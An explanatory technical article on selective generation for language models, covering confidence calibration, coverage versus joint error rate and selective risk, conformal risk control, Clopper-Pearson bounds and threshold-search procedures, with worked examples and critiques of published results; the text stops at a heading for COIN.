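# Selective generation and abstention with certified error rates for language models

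## Answering, abstaining and three kinds of error rate

In selective generation, a language model answers some questions and declines the rest according to a set rule. Language models often produce fluent text that is false, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little chance of noticing. Withholding doubtful answers makes the remaining ones more reliable but leaves some questions unanswered. A selective system *abstains* when it gives no answer and *defers* when it passes the question to another model or to a person.

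The idea of letting a system abstain predates language models by decades. Chi-Keung Chow developed the theory of rejecting doubtful inputs for pattern-recognition machines. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the field and studied its central trade-off between how often a system answers and how accurate its answers are. More recently, researchers working on language models have tried to prove limits on the error rate, so that developers can state in advance that at most, say, 10% of answers will be wrong. The meaning of such a guarantee depends on what the 10% is a percentage of.

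Most methods share the set-up that Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe. The model is fixed and nobody retrains it. For each question $x$ a function $g$ computes a *confidence score* $g(x)$, which can be any number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. One of their scores comes from asking the model the same question several times and counting how many of the replies agree. The system answers if $g(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the *threshold*, and abstains otherwise. To choose $\lambda$, developers use a *calibration set*: questions that played no part in training the model, each with a label recording whether the model's answer was right or wrong. (Labelling free-form answers takes a correctness rule, which may be as crude as exact match or as elaborate as a second model acting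 as judge.)

### Why a confidence of 0.9 is not a 10% error rate

A simple shortcut for keeping errors to at most 10%, without a calibration set, is to answer only when the confidence is at least 0.9. This works if the score is *perfectly calibrated*. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of this term, which is that for every $t$ between 0 and 1, answers with score $t$ are right with probability $t$. The shortcut is then a little cautious, since many of the answers above the threshold have scores well over 0.9.

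Real confidence scores miss this standard by amounts that vary with the model and the subject. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer questions from a folder of financial documents and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on about 95% of the answers it rated 90 or higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all its answers that high and was right on 83%. Sánchez's audit found that the automatic grader marks some right answers wrong, so the real shortfall is probably smaller. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, tested models on questions about local culture in 11 language groups and found that most were right only 20–50% of the time even where they reported more than 90% confidence.

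Models can also be underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident overall. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found the same split when models had to name the writer of a text. Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%. An operator who sets a confidence threshold of 0.9 for every model therefore gets too many errors from overconfident models and needless abstentions from underconfident ones.

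Selecting questions by a model's confidence can make its overconfidence worse on the questions selected. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103. Research mathematics is an extreme case, but an answering rule also keeps the questions with the highest scores, including those whose scores are too high by accident.

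Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, tested the shortcut on trivia questions with two models that are now old. They asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true and kept the answers that scored at least one minus the target error rate. The error rate exceeded the target, and the shortcut kept fewer of the good answers than their calibrated method did.

Rescaling scores on labelled data can make them better calibrated without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a one-parameter correction removed most of the calibration error from two models' probabilities. For one of them, Jais, nearly every corrected score then sat close to the model's average accuracy, and a right answer outscored a wrong one in only 58–60% of pairs, where chance would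 give 50%. Such scores are nearly useless for choosing which questions to answer. A selection rule needs scores that tend to rank right answers above wrong ones, and labelled data to establish the error rate at each threshold.

### Coverage and the error rates

For a rule with a fixed threshold and a question drawn at random from the population the rule will serve, let $A = 1$ if the system answers and $W = 1$ if the model's answer is wrong, whether or not it is shown. For a batch of questions, let $S$ be the number of answers the rule selects and $V$ the number of those that are wrong. Let $G$ be the number of acceptable answers in the whole batch and $T$ the number of those that the rule selects.

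As a running example, suppose the system receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 60 of those wrong. Suppose 260 of the 400 answers it withholds are also right, so the model would be right 800 times if it answered every question.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $\Pr(A=1)$ | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Joint error rate | $\Pr(A=1, W=1)$ | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
| Selective risk | $\Pr(W=1 \mid A=1)$ | 60 / 600 = 10% |
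| Batch false discovery rate | $\mathbb{E}[V/\max(S,1)]$ | 60 / 600 = 10% in this batch |
| Power | $\mathbb{E}[T/\max(G,1)]$ | 540 / 800 = 67.5% in this batch |

The joint error rate equals selective risk times coverage, here 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, so it never exceeds selective risk. It can be low simply because the system rarely answers. A system that answers only 100 of the 1,000 questions and gets 60 of them wrong also has a joint error rate of 6%, but its selective risk is 60%. A system that never answers has a joint error rate of zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns about this difference between joint error rate and selective risk when it describes the guarantee of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the joint error rate.

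An operator who bears the consequences of every wrong answer the system gives, and who knows how many questions come in, can use the joint error rate to estimate how many wrong answers to expect. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this rate "generalized risk" and recommends it for comparing systems across many thresholds, because it measures silent failures over all questions. A user looking at an answer needs the selective risk, which counts only the questions the system answered.

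The choice of error rate can reverse a comparison between models. In Chen and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 38.8% of questions and was wrong on 21.7% of all questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 2.6% and was wrong on 29.6%. Claude is therefore the safer model by joint error rate. Gemini is safer by selective risk, because it was wrong on 30.4% of the questions it answered, compared with 35.5% for Claude.

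Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so it never increases the joint error rate, but it can increase selective risk. If a stricter threshold in the running example drops another 100 answers, of which only 5 were wrong, then 55 wrong answers remain among 500. The joint error rate falls to 5.5%, while selective risk rises to 11%. Selective risk is harder to certify mainly because it can rise in this way.

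The batch false discovery rate applies when questions arrive together, as when a hospital generates a day's radiology reports and must decide which to pass to doctors. It is the share of selected answers that are wrong, averaged over batches, with an empty selection counted as zero. If the questions are independent and the threshold is fixed, it equals the selective risk times the probability that at least one answer is selected, so the two are nearly equal in a large batch. They can differ more when the threshold depends on the batch. Suppose a rule selects 600 reports on half the days, 60 of them wrong, and selects nothing on the other days. The batch false discovery rate is then 5%, the mean of 10% and 0%, while the selective risk is 10%.

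Gui and colleagues credit the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg with an argument for counting the error rate as zero when no answers in a batch are selected. If all of a model's answers are wrong, any rule that ever selects one has a selective risk of 100%, so no rule that sometimes answers can meet a target below 100%. The batch false discovery rate is then the probability of selecting anything, which a rule can keep low by selecting rarely.

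The term "false discovery rate" means different things in different papers. Lee and colleagues use it for selective risk, while Gui and colleagues use it for the batch quantity and mention "marginal FDR" as a name for selective risk.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold produces one value of coverage and one of selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which shows everything that a given model and score can achieve together. (Some authors plot accuracy instead, which turns the picture upside down.)

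At the right-hand end of the curve, the system answers everything and the risk is the model's error rate, 20% in the running example. Further left on the curve, the system drops its lowest-scoring answers, which reduces the risk if the score is useful but leaves it at about 20% if the score is random. The example's two thresholds give a risk of 10% at 60% coverage and 11% at 50% coverage, so the risk rises slightly between these points as coverage falls. For a target of 10%, the point to use is the rightmost one with a risk of 10% or less.

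Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal in which the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all questions is $a$, the ideal risk is zero up to coverage $a$ and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. In the example, a perfect score would give zero risk at 80% coverage and 11.1% risk at 90% coverage. The actual system has 10% risk at 60% coverage, where the ideal is zero. Part of this gap comes from questions that are inherently ambiguous or beyond the model, and part from bad ordering. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores cannot reduce the second part, because it leaves the order, and hence the whole curve, unchanged.

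Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets that area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. Few operators choose their coverage that way, and two scores with equal areas can differ considerably at a 5% target.

A curve drawn from a calibration set is only an estimate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the risk measured on a sample from the true risk in deployment. The left-hand end of the curve is especially uncertain because it rests on few answers. With ten answers, one mistake changes the measured risk by ten percentage points. Choosing the rightmost point under the line also tends to select a point whose measured risk is, by chance, lower than its true risk.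 *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a statistical question separate from whether the confidence values are calibrated.

### Chow's rule

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for choosing when to abstain if the true probability of error on each question is known. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $\varepsilon$, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the answer to $x$ is wrong. The expected loss is $r(x)$ for answering and $\varepsilon$ for abstaining, so the system should answer when $r(x) < \varepsilon$ and abstain when $r(x) > \varepsilon$.

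Often nobody can say how bad an abstention is relative to an error, so the aim is instead to answer as many questions as possible while keeping selective risk at or below a target. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule is again a threshold on $r(x)$, as is the best rule for minimising risk at a required coverage. They proved this for any fixed model, however poor. Intuitively, if a rule answers a riskier question and declines a safer one, swapping them lowers the risk without changing coverage.

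The threshold need not equal the target. Suppose that half the questions have a 2% chance of error and half have a 15% chance. Answering everything gives a selective risk of 8.5%, which meets a 10% target, so the best rule answers the 15% questions too. If the riskier half instead has a 30% chance of error, the best rule answers all the safe questions and a random 40% of the risky ones, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of exactly 10%. Random selection is only necessary when many questions tie at the threshold.

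Nobody knows $r(x)$ for a language model. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's result assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are bad. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that one only has to know on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A score that ranks questions in the same order as $r(x)$ is therefore as good as $r(x)$ itself, provided one can find the right threshold.

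### What a guarantee from a calibration set means

Finding the threshold from a sample requires an assumption that links the calibration questions to future ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that the calibration examples and the new example are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because a question drawn once cannot be drawn again. Lee and colleagues make the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

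Both assumptions fail if the questions change. A threshold calibrated on pub-quiz trivia has no guarantee on questions about tax law. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fits a calibrator on one question collection, applies it unchanged to another, and claims no finite-sample guarantee for the result.

The calibration set is itself a random draw, and an unlucky one produces a bad threshold. Write $\hat\lambda$ for the threshold that a method picks, $R(\hat\lambda)$ for the true error rate of the resulting rule (joint or selective, as the case may be), and $\alpha$ for the target. An *average guarantee* is

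$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha,$$

where the average runs over calibration sets. A *high-probability guarantee* is

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a rule above the target.

Suppose many hospitals each calibrate their own system with $\alpha$ = 10%. Under an average guarantee, half of them could end up with a true error rate of 5% and half with 15%. Under a high-probability guarantee with $\delta$ = 5%, the chance that any given hospital ends up above 10% is at most one in twenty, though the guarantee does not limit how far above. The $\delta$ is a probability over calibration sets, but it is often misread as the chance that an answer is wrong.

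The stronger, high-probability guarantee reduces coverage because the method must leave a wider safety margin. In the bounds that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues discuss, the margin for an average guarantee shrinks like $1/n$ with the number $n$ of calibration examples, while the simplest margin for a high-probability guarantee shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, these margins are about 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points, though sharper bounds narrow the difference. An average guarantee also implies a weak high-probability guarantee. For example, an average joint error rate of 6% implies only that the chance of a rate of 60% or more is at most one in ten.

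All of these guarantees apply to a population of questions, not to any single answer. In the running example, the 600 answers might consist of 500 on geography, 20 of them wrong, and 100 on medieval law, 40 of them wrong. The selective risk is then 10%, as certified, but an answer about medieval law has a 40% chance of being wrong.

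## Limiting wrong answers over all questions

The joint error rate is the easiest error rate to certify, because raising the threshold can never increase it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues built a method called *conformal abstention* on this property. For a question $x$ with reference answer $y$, they define the loss at threshold $\lambda$ as

$$\ell(x,y;\lambda)=\mathbf{1}\{g(x)\ge\lambda\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model's answer to } x \text{ is wrong}\}.$$

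The average of this loss over all questions is the joint error rate. If the model's answer is right, the loss is 0 at every threshold. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 1 until the threshold passes $g(x)$ and 0 from then on. Since abstaining on everything would meet any target, the method looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss at or below $\alpha$.

### The calibration rule

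The rule for finding that threshold comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, who proved it for any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold does. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration questions. The rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the average loss over the $n$ calibration questions and the next question, on the pessimistic assumption that the system answers the next one wrong. If the system gives $k$ wrong answers on the calibration set, the condition becomes $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$, or $k\le\alpha(n+1)-1$.

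With $n$ = 999 and $\alpha$ = 5%, the rule allows at most 49 wrong answers. A developer can sort the calibration questions from highest score to lowest, go down the list and stop just before the 50th wrong answer. If that point is halfway down, the system answers about 500 questions and gets 49 wrong, which is a selective risk of 9.8%. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, $1/(n+1)$ alone exceeds 5% and the system has to abstain on everything.

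The proof pools the 999 calibration questions with the new one and compares the rule with one that uses all 1,000 labels, including the new question's label, which is unknown in practice. Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 50 of the 1,000 questions wrongly. This threshold depends only on which questions are in the pool, not on their order. Since the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly at $\lambda'$ is at most 5%. The threshold $\hat\lambda$ that the real rule picks allows at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set, so it allows at most 50 in the pool whatever happens on the new question. Therefore $\hat\lambda$ is at least as high as $\lambda'$, and since raising the threshold cannot add wrong answers, the 5% bound also holds at $\hat\lambda$.

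*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits this argument into two steps. First, a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable when one example is added to or removed from the data. Second, this stability gives the error guarantee. The second step also holds for other losses, but the original rule can fail badly on them.

Tied scores can let too many wrong answers through if the rule from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is read literally. Their system answers when the score equals the threshold, and they define the threshold as an infimum, a limit that the acceptable thresholds may approach without reaching. Suppose 80 wrong calibration answers share the top score of 10. Every threshold above 10 is acceptable and 10 itself is not, but the infimum is 10, so the system would give all 80 answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against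 Which Oracle?*, avoid this problem by searching a fixed list of thresholds, and Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, avoid it by rejecting answers that tie with the threshold.

The rule leaves little of the allowed error unused. If no scores tie and the model makes enough mistakes to need the rule, the average joint error rate is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$. Chen and Li's experiments on competition mathematics closely match the theory. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the rule allows 18 wrong answers, and its average error rate should be at most 19/301, or 6.31%. Over 2,000 random re-splits of one problem collection, the average was 6.31%. Random re-splitting makes the problems exchangeable by construction, so this result confirms the mathematics but does not test the exchangeability assumption.

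### What a high-probability guarantee costs

The rule's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. In the example with 999 questions, assuming independent draws and no ties, nearly half of calibration sets lead to a true joint error rate above 5%, and about one in twenty leads to a rate above 6.2%.

For a high-probability guarantee, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the joint error rate at each threshold and take the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. Because the error rate never rises with the threshold, the bound only has to hold at the one point where the true rate crosses $\alpha$, and the method needs no correction for trying many thresholds. The bounds differ considerably in how many wrong answers they allow. Working them out for 999 calibration questions, with both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, gives:

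| Method | Guarantee | Wrong calibration answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average | 49 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | High-probability | 38 |
| Bernoulli KL | High-probability | 27 |
| Empirical Bernstein | High-probability | 27 |
| Hoeffding | High-probability | 11 |

Hoeffding's bound adds the same 3.9 percentage points however rare the errors are. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the losses, which is small when errors are rare. In the form given by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, it is

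$$L_n+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The Bernoulli KL bound is the largest error rate $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(L_n,p)\le\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)/n$, where kl is the relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues write it, reduces to an exact binomial calculation when every loss is 0 or 1. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 999 would contain 38 or fewer errors about 4.4% of the time, so observing 38 errors rules out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

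They also describe strengthening the average guarantee directly by splitting the calibration set into parts, calibrating on each and keeping the highest threshold. With $\delta$ = 5% this takes three parts, but the guaranteed limit on the error rate rises to $e\alpha$, or 13.6% for a 5% target. They left this method out of their experiments because correcting for the factor $e$ would cause too many abstentions.

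### Agreement between samples as a confidence score

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but the score determines how many questions the system answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues base their scores on how consistently a model answers a question, since its answers tend to vary more when they are guesses. A mistake that the model repeats every time therefore also gets a high score. In their experiments, the model first gives its *greedy* answer, produced with random sampling turned off. It then answers the same question ten more times with sampling on.

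For the *match count*, the model rates the similarity of the greedy answer to each of the ten samples from 0 to 10, using a prompt that includes the question. The score is the number of samples whose rating passes a cutoff. For the *expected match count*, one prompt lists all ten samples, and the model estimates how many mean the same as the greedy answer. The score is the average of its possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If it gives 50% to "8", 30% to "9" and 20% to "10", the score is 8.7. This method takes one call instead of ten and produces fewer ties, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

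As an alternative, they tested the log-probability of the greedy answer, which needs no extra samples but tends to be lower for longer answers. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 12%, while a one-token answer with the same certainty per token has 90%. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length did not help in their experiments.

### Results with Gemini Pro

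The experiments used Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, so the error rates are of historical interest only. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers. Temporal Sequences asks when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw them during the day. The model often answered these questions with a paragraph of reasoning. The table gives the results of conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets (800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences). The last column is the joint error rate divided by coverage.

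| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error rate | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
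| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | – |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 16% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% | 23% |

All the joint error rates were within their targets. Both match scores were useful on Temporal Sequences, where the model gave wrong answers about 12% of the time when it answered nearly everything. Log-probability did much worse, as expected with long answers.

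The match scores performed poorly on TriviaQA at the 10% target. Using plain match count meant abstaining on every question, because so many wrong answers had the top score of 10 that they exceeded the limit even at the strictest useful threshold. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when models wrote database queries and the score was the share of 50 samples that agreed. Under their stricter labels, all four models had to abstain on every question to meet a 5% limit.

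With the expected match count score, the model answered 35% of the TriviaQA questions. About 20% of those answers were wrong, which is roughly the model's error rate without abstention, so declining 65% of questions at random would have done about as well. The test set had only 200 questions, so the 20% figure is based on about 14 wrong answers, and the score may be somewhat better than this result suggests.

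The researchers also ran an uncalibrated baseline, which picks the lowest threshold whose measured joint error rate is within the target. It omits the $1/(n+1)$ term, so it allows at most one more wrong calibration answer than the conformal rule. This difference matters only when the calibration set is small. With 20 TriviaQA questions and a 10% target, the baseline's error rate averaged 12.5% with expected match count and 14.0% with log-probability, while the conformal rule's averaged 6.4% and 4.3%. On Temporal Sequences with a 5% target, the baseline's error rate with expected match count averaged 7.9% with ten calibration questions and still 5.9% with 60. With 800 TriviaQA questions, the two methods were nearly identical, at 7.2% and 7.1%.

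The reported results for the high-probability bounds are less reliable. With ten calibration questions, the Bernoulli KL formula cannot give a bound below 34%, even if no answer is wrong, so a system with a 10% target would have to abstain on every question. But the reported abstention rate on Temporal Sequences is 0.4%. The reported empirical Bernstein bounds are too high. With 300 questions and complete abstention, the reported bound for expected match count is 45.6%, while the printed formula gives about 1.4%. The experiments therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that empirical Bernstein is much worse than the other bounds. At 999 questions, its formula gives about the same bound as Bernoulli KL.

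### When a limit over all questions is the right one

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends this kind of limit when only a fixed number of errors can be tolerated. If a support desk receives 10,000 questions a month and can correct 500 wrong replies, it needs a joint error rate of at most 5%. The expected number of wrong replies then stays within 500 whether the system answers 9,000 questions or 2,000.

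A person reading an answer needs the selective risk instead, and Chen and Li's results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, show how much higher it can be. On hard mathematics problems, with a 6.5% target and the larger of two limits on output length, the system gave wrong answers to 6.5% of all problems and right answers to 18.0%. About 27% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, about four times the target. Calibration still helped, since 52% were wrong without it.

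An uninformative score can meet a joint limit. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, answering a random half of them gives a joint error rate of 10%, although about 20% of the answers given are still wrong. The limit also becomes looser when the system receives questions it will always decline. Suppose an operator expands the calibration set from 999 questions to 1,999 by adding requests in a language the model cannot read, all with very low scores. The rule now allows 99 wrong answers instead of 49, all of them on the original questions. The certified rate would still be 5% even though the answers had become worse.

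The certificate also depends on the labels and on the source of the questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the joint error rate was close to the 10% target when measured with the labels used for calibration. Database experts also judged the answers from two of the models, and by their labels the rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. Chen and Li applied thresholds from one mathematics collection to a harder one. With a target of 6.5%, their smaller model's joint error rate rose to 9.8% and 12.8% under the two output limits.

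An operator who wants at most 10% of the given answers to be wrong cannot calculate the required joint error target from current coverage alone, because lowering the target changes the threshold and therefore the coverage. A joint error rate of 5% would be enough at 50% coverage, but not at lower coverage. In the TriviaQA results for expected match count, halving the target from 20% to 10% reduced coverage from 88% to 35%, and the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 16% to 20%. That increase is within the noise of a 200-question test, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

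## Certifying the error rate among answered questions

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, published an algorithm that picks a threshold for an image classifier so that the selective risk stays below a target, with a high-probability guarantee. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, brought the same kind of guarantee to question answering with language models. Both methods rest on the same bound for a single threshold and differ in how they search for the threshold, which is also where their proofs run into trouble. (Angelopoulos also derives an average guarantee for selective risk from the stability argument described earlier.)

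### The bound at a fixed threshold

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold before looking at any labels, and the system then answers $m$ of the calibration questions. If the calibration questions are independent draws from one population, the answered ones are independent draws from the part of that population that the system answers. Each answer is therefore wrong with the same probability $R$, the selective risk, and the number of wrong answers $k$ follows a binomial distribution with parameters $m$ and $R$.

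The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, turns $k$ into an upper limit on $R$. It is the largest error rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

$$U_\delta(k,m)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

The bound falls below the true error rate only when the calibration set contains so few errors that the probability of seeing that few or fewer, at the true rate, is less than δ. This happens for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

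If no answer is wrong, the sum has the single term $(1-p)^m$ and the bound is $1-\delta^{1/m}$. Certifying a 5% limit with δ = 5% then requires $0.95^m\le 0.05$, which takes 59 answered questions. A 1% limit takes 299. Every error raises the requirement:

| Wrong answers | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
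| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Only answered questions count, so a system with 30% coverage needs about 1,000 labelled questions to collect 299 answers. In the running example, 60 of 600 answers were wrong, which certifies a selective risk of at most about 12.2%. Certifying 10% would have required 47 or fewer wrong answers.

### Why searching for a threshold costs more

The bound assumes that the threshold was chosen without using the labels. Suppose a score is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, and just over 5% of answers are wrong at every threshold. A developer checks the 59 highest-scoring calibration answers and certifies a 5% limit if none is wrong. If that fails, the developer tries the top 93 and allows one error, then the top 124 and allows two. Each check alone would produce a false certificate at most 5% of the time, but the three together do so about 9.3% of the time, and further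 checks raise that rate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a test of many hypotheses at once. For each candidate threshold $\lambda_j$, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $m$ answers if the error rate were α, and it is at most δ exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most α. The procedure must keep the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false rejection, at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the target, so a developer can use the same data to pick the one that answers the most questions.

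The simplest way to do this is a *union bound*, or Bonferroni correction. The developer fixes $N$ thresholds in advance and tests each at δ/$N$, which keeps the chance of any false certificate to at most δ. With 100 thresholds, certifying a 5% error rate takes 149 answers without an error, instead of 59. The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same questions, so their tests tend to fail together.

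*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strict to loose, then tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives a short proof. The labels don't affect which threshold is the first in the order with a true risk above α. The procedure can return a threshold with risk above α only if this one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence.

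The drawback is that one early failure ends the search. Under a 5% target, a sequence that starts where the system answers 59 calibration questions stops if a single answer is wrong, whereas one that starts at 300 answers can continue with up to eight errors. If it is unclear where to start, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using several starting points and dividing δ among them.

A developer can also choose the threshold on a separate *development set* of labelled questions and test it once on the calibration set. Only one hypothesis is then tested, so 59 answers without an error are again enough. This method requires additional labelled questions, and a threshold that did well on the development set may still fail the test.

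### The binary search of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm examines only a few thresholds. It sorts the calibration examples by confidence and starts with the middle threshold. If the bound there is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 examples this takes ten steps, so the algorithm computes each bound at δ/10. *COIN* aside, the method is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

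Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that the search may miss a threshold that meets the target, because selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose the target is 5%, and the risk is 4% at 70% coverage but 6% at 50% coverage and below. The search starts near 50% coverage, where the risk is too high, then moves to stricter thresholds and never tests 70%. This loses coverage but doesn't by itself produce a false certificate. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried together with the bound there, and the theorem concerns that bound, not the target. A user who checks whether the returned bound is below the target will notice the failure.

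The proof has a more serious gap. It treats the threshold at each step as fixed, applies the binomial bound at δ/10, and adds the failure probabilities of the ten steps. But only the first threshold is independent of the labels. The errors counted at each step determine the next threshold, so the second is one of two possible thresholds, the third is one of four, and so on. Given that the search has reached a particular threshold, the number of errors above it no longer follows the binomial distribution that the bound assumes.

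For a list of thresholds fixed in advance, the certificate remains valid if stricter thresholds never have higher true risk. An ideal search that used the true risks to decide each step would visit at most ten thresholds, which don't depend on the labels. The real search follows the same path until its first mistake. If that mistake is to reject a good threshold, the search moves on to stricter ones, which are all good too. A false certificate therefore requires accepting a bad threshold on the ideal path, and the probability of that is at most δ because each of the ten tests uses only its share of δ.

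This argument fails when the risk can go up and down, because a stricter threshold may then be worse than the one the search has just left. A safe union bound must then cover every threshold the search could have reached, which is nearly all 1,000. If none of the answers is wrong, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 104 answers at δ/10 and 194 at δ/1,000. Fixed-sequence testing needs only 59 because it tests each threshold at the full δ, so there is little reason to use the binary search today.

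The experiments used image classifiers and δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the algorithm answered 78.6% of the test images at a target error rate of 1%, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, an answer counted as right if the true class was among the model's five guesses. At a 2% target, the better network answered 59% of the images, and 1.89% of those answers were wrong.

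The error rates on new images stayed within the targets in every experiment, but the reported limits are lower than the formula allows, so the calibration data did not support a 99.9% guarantee at those levels. In the CIFAR-10 case, about 31 of 3,911 calibration answers were wrong. With δ = 0.1% divided across 13 steps, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5%, while the reported limit is 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, the formula gives about 2.3%, while the reported limit is 2.0%.

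### COIN

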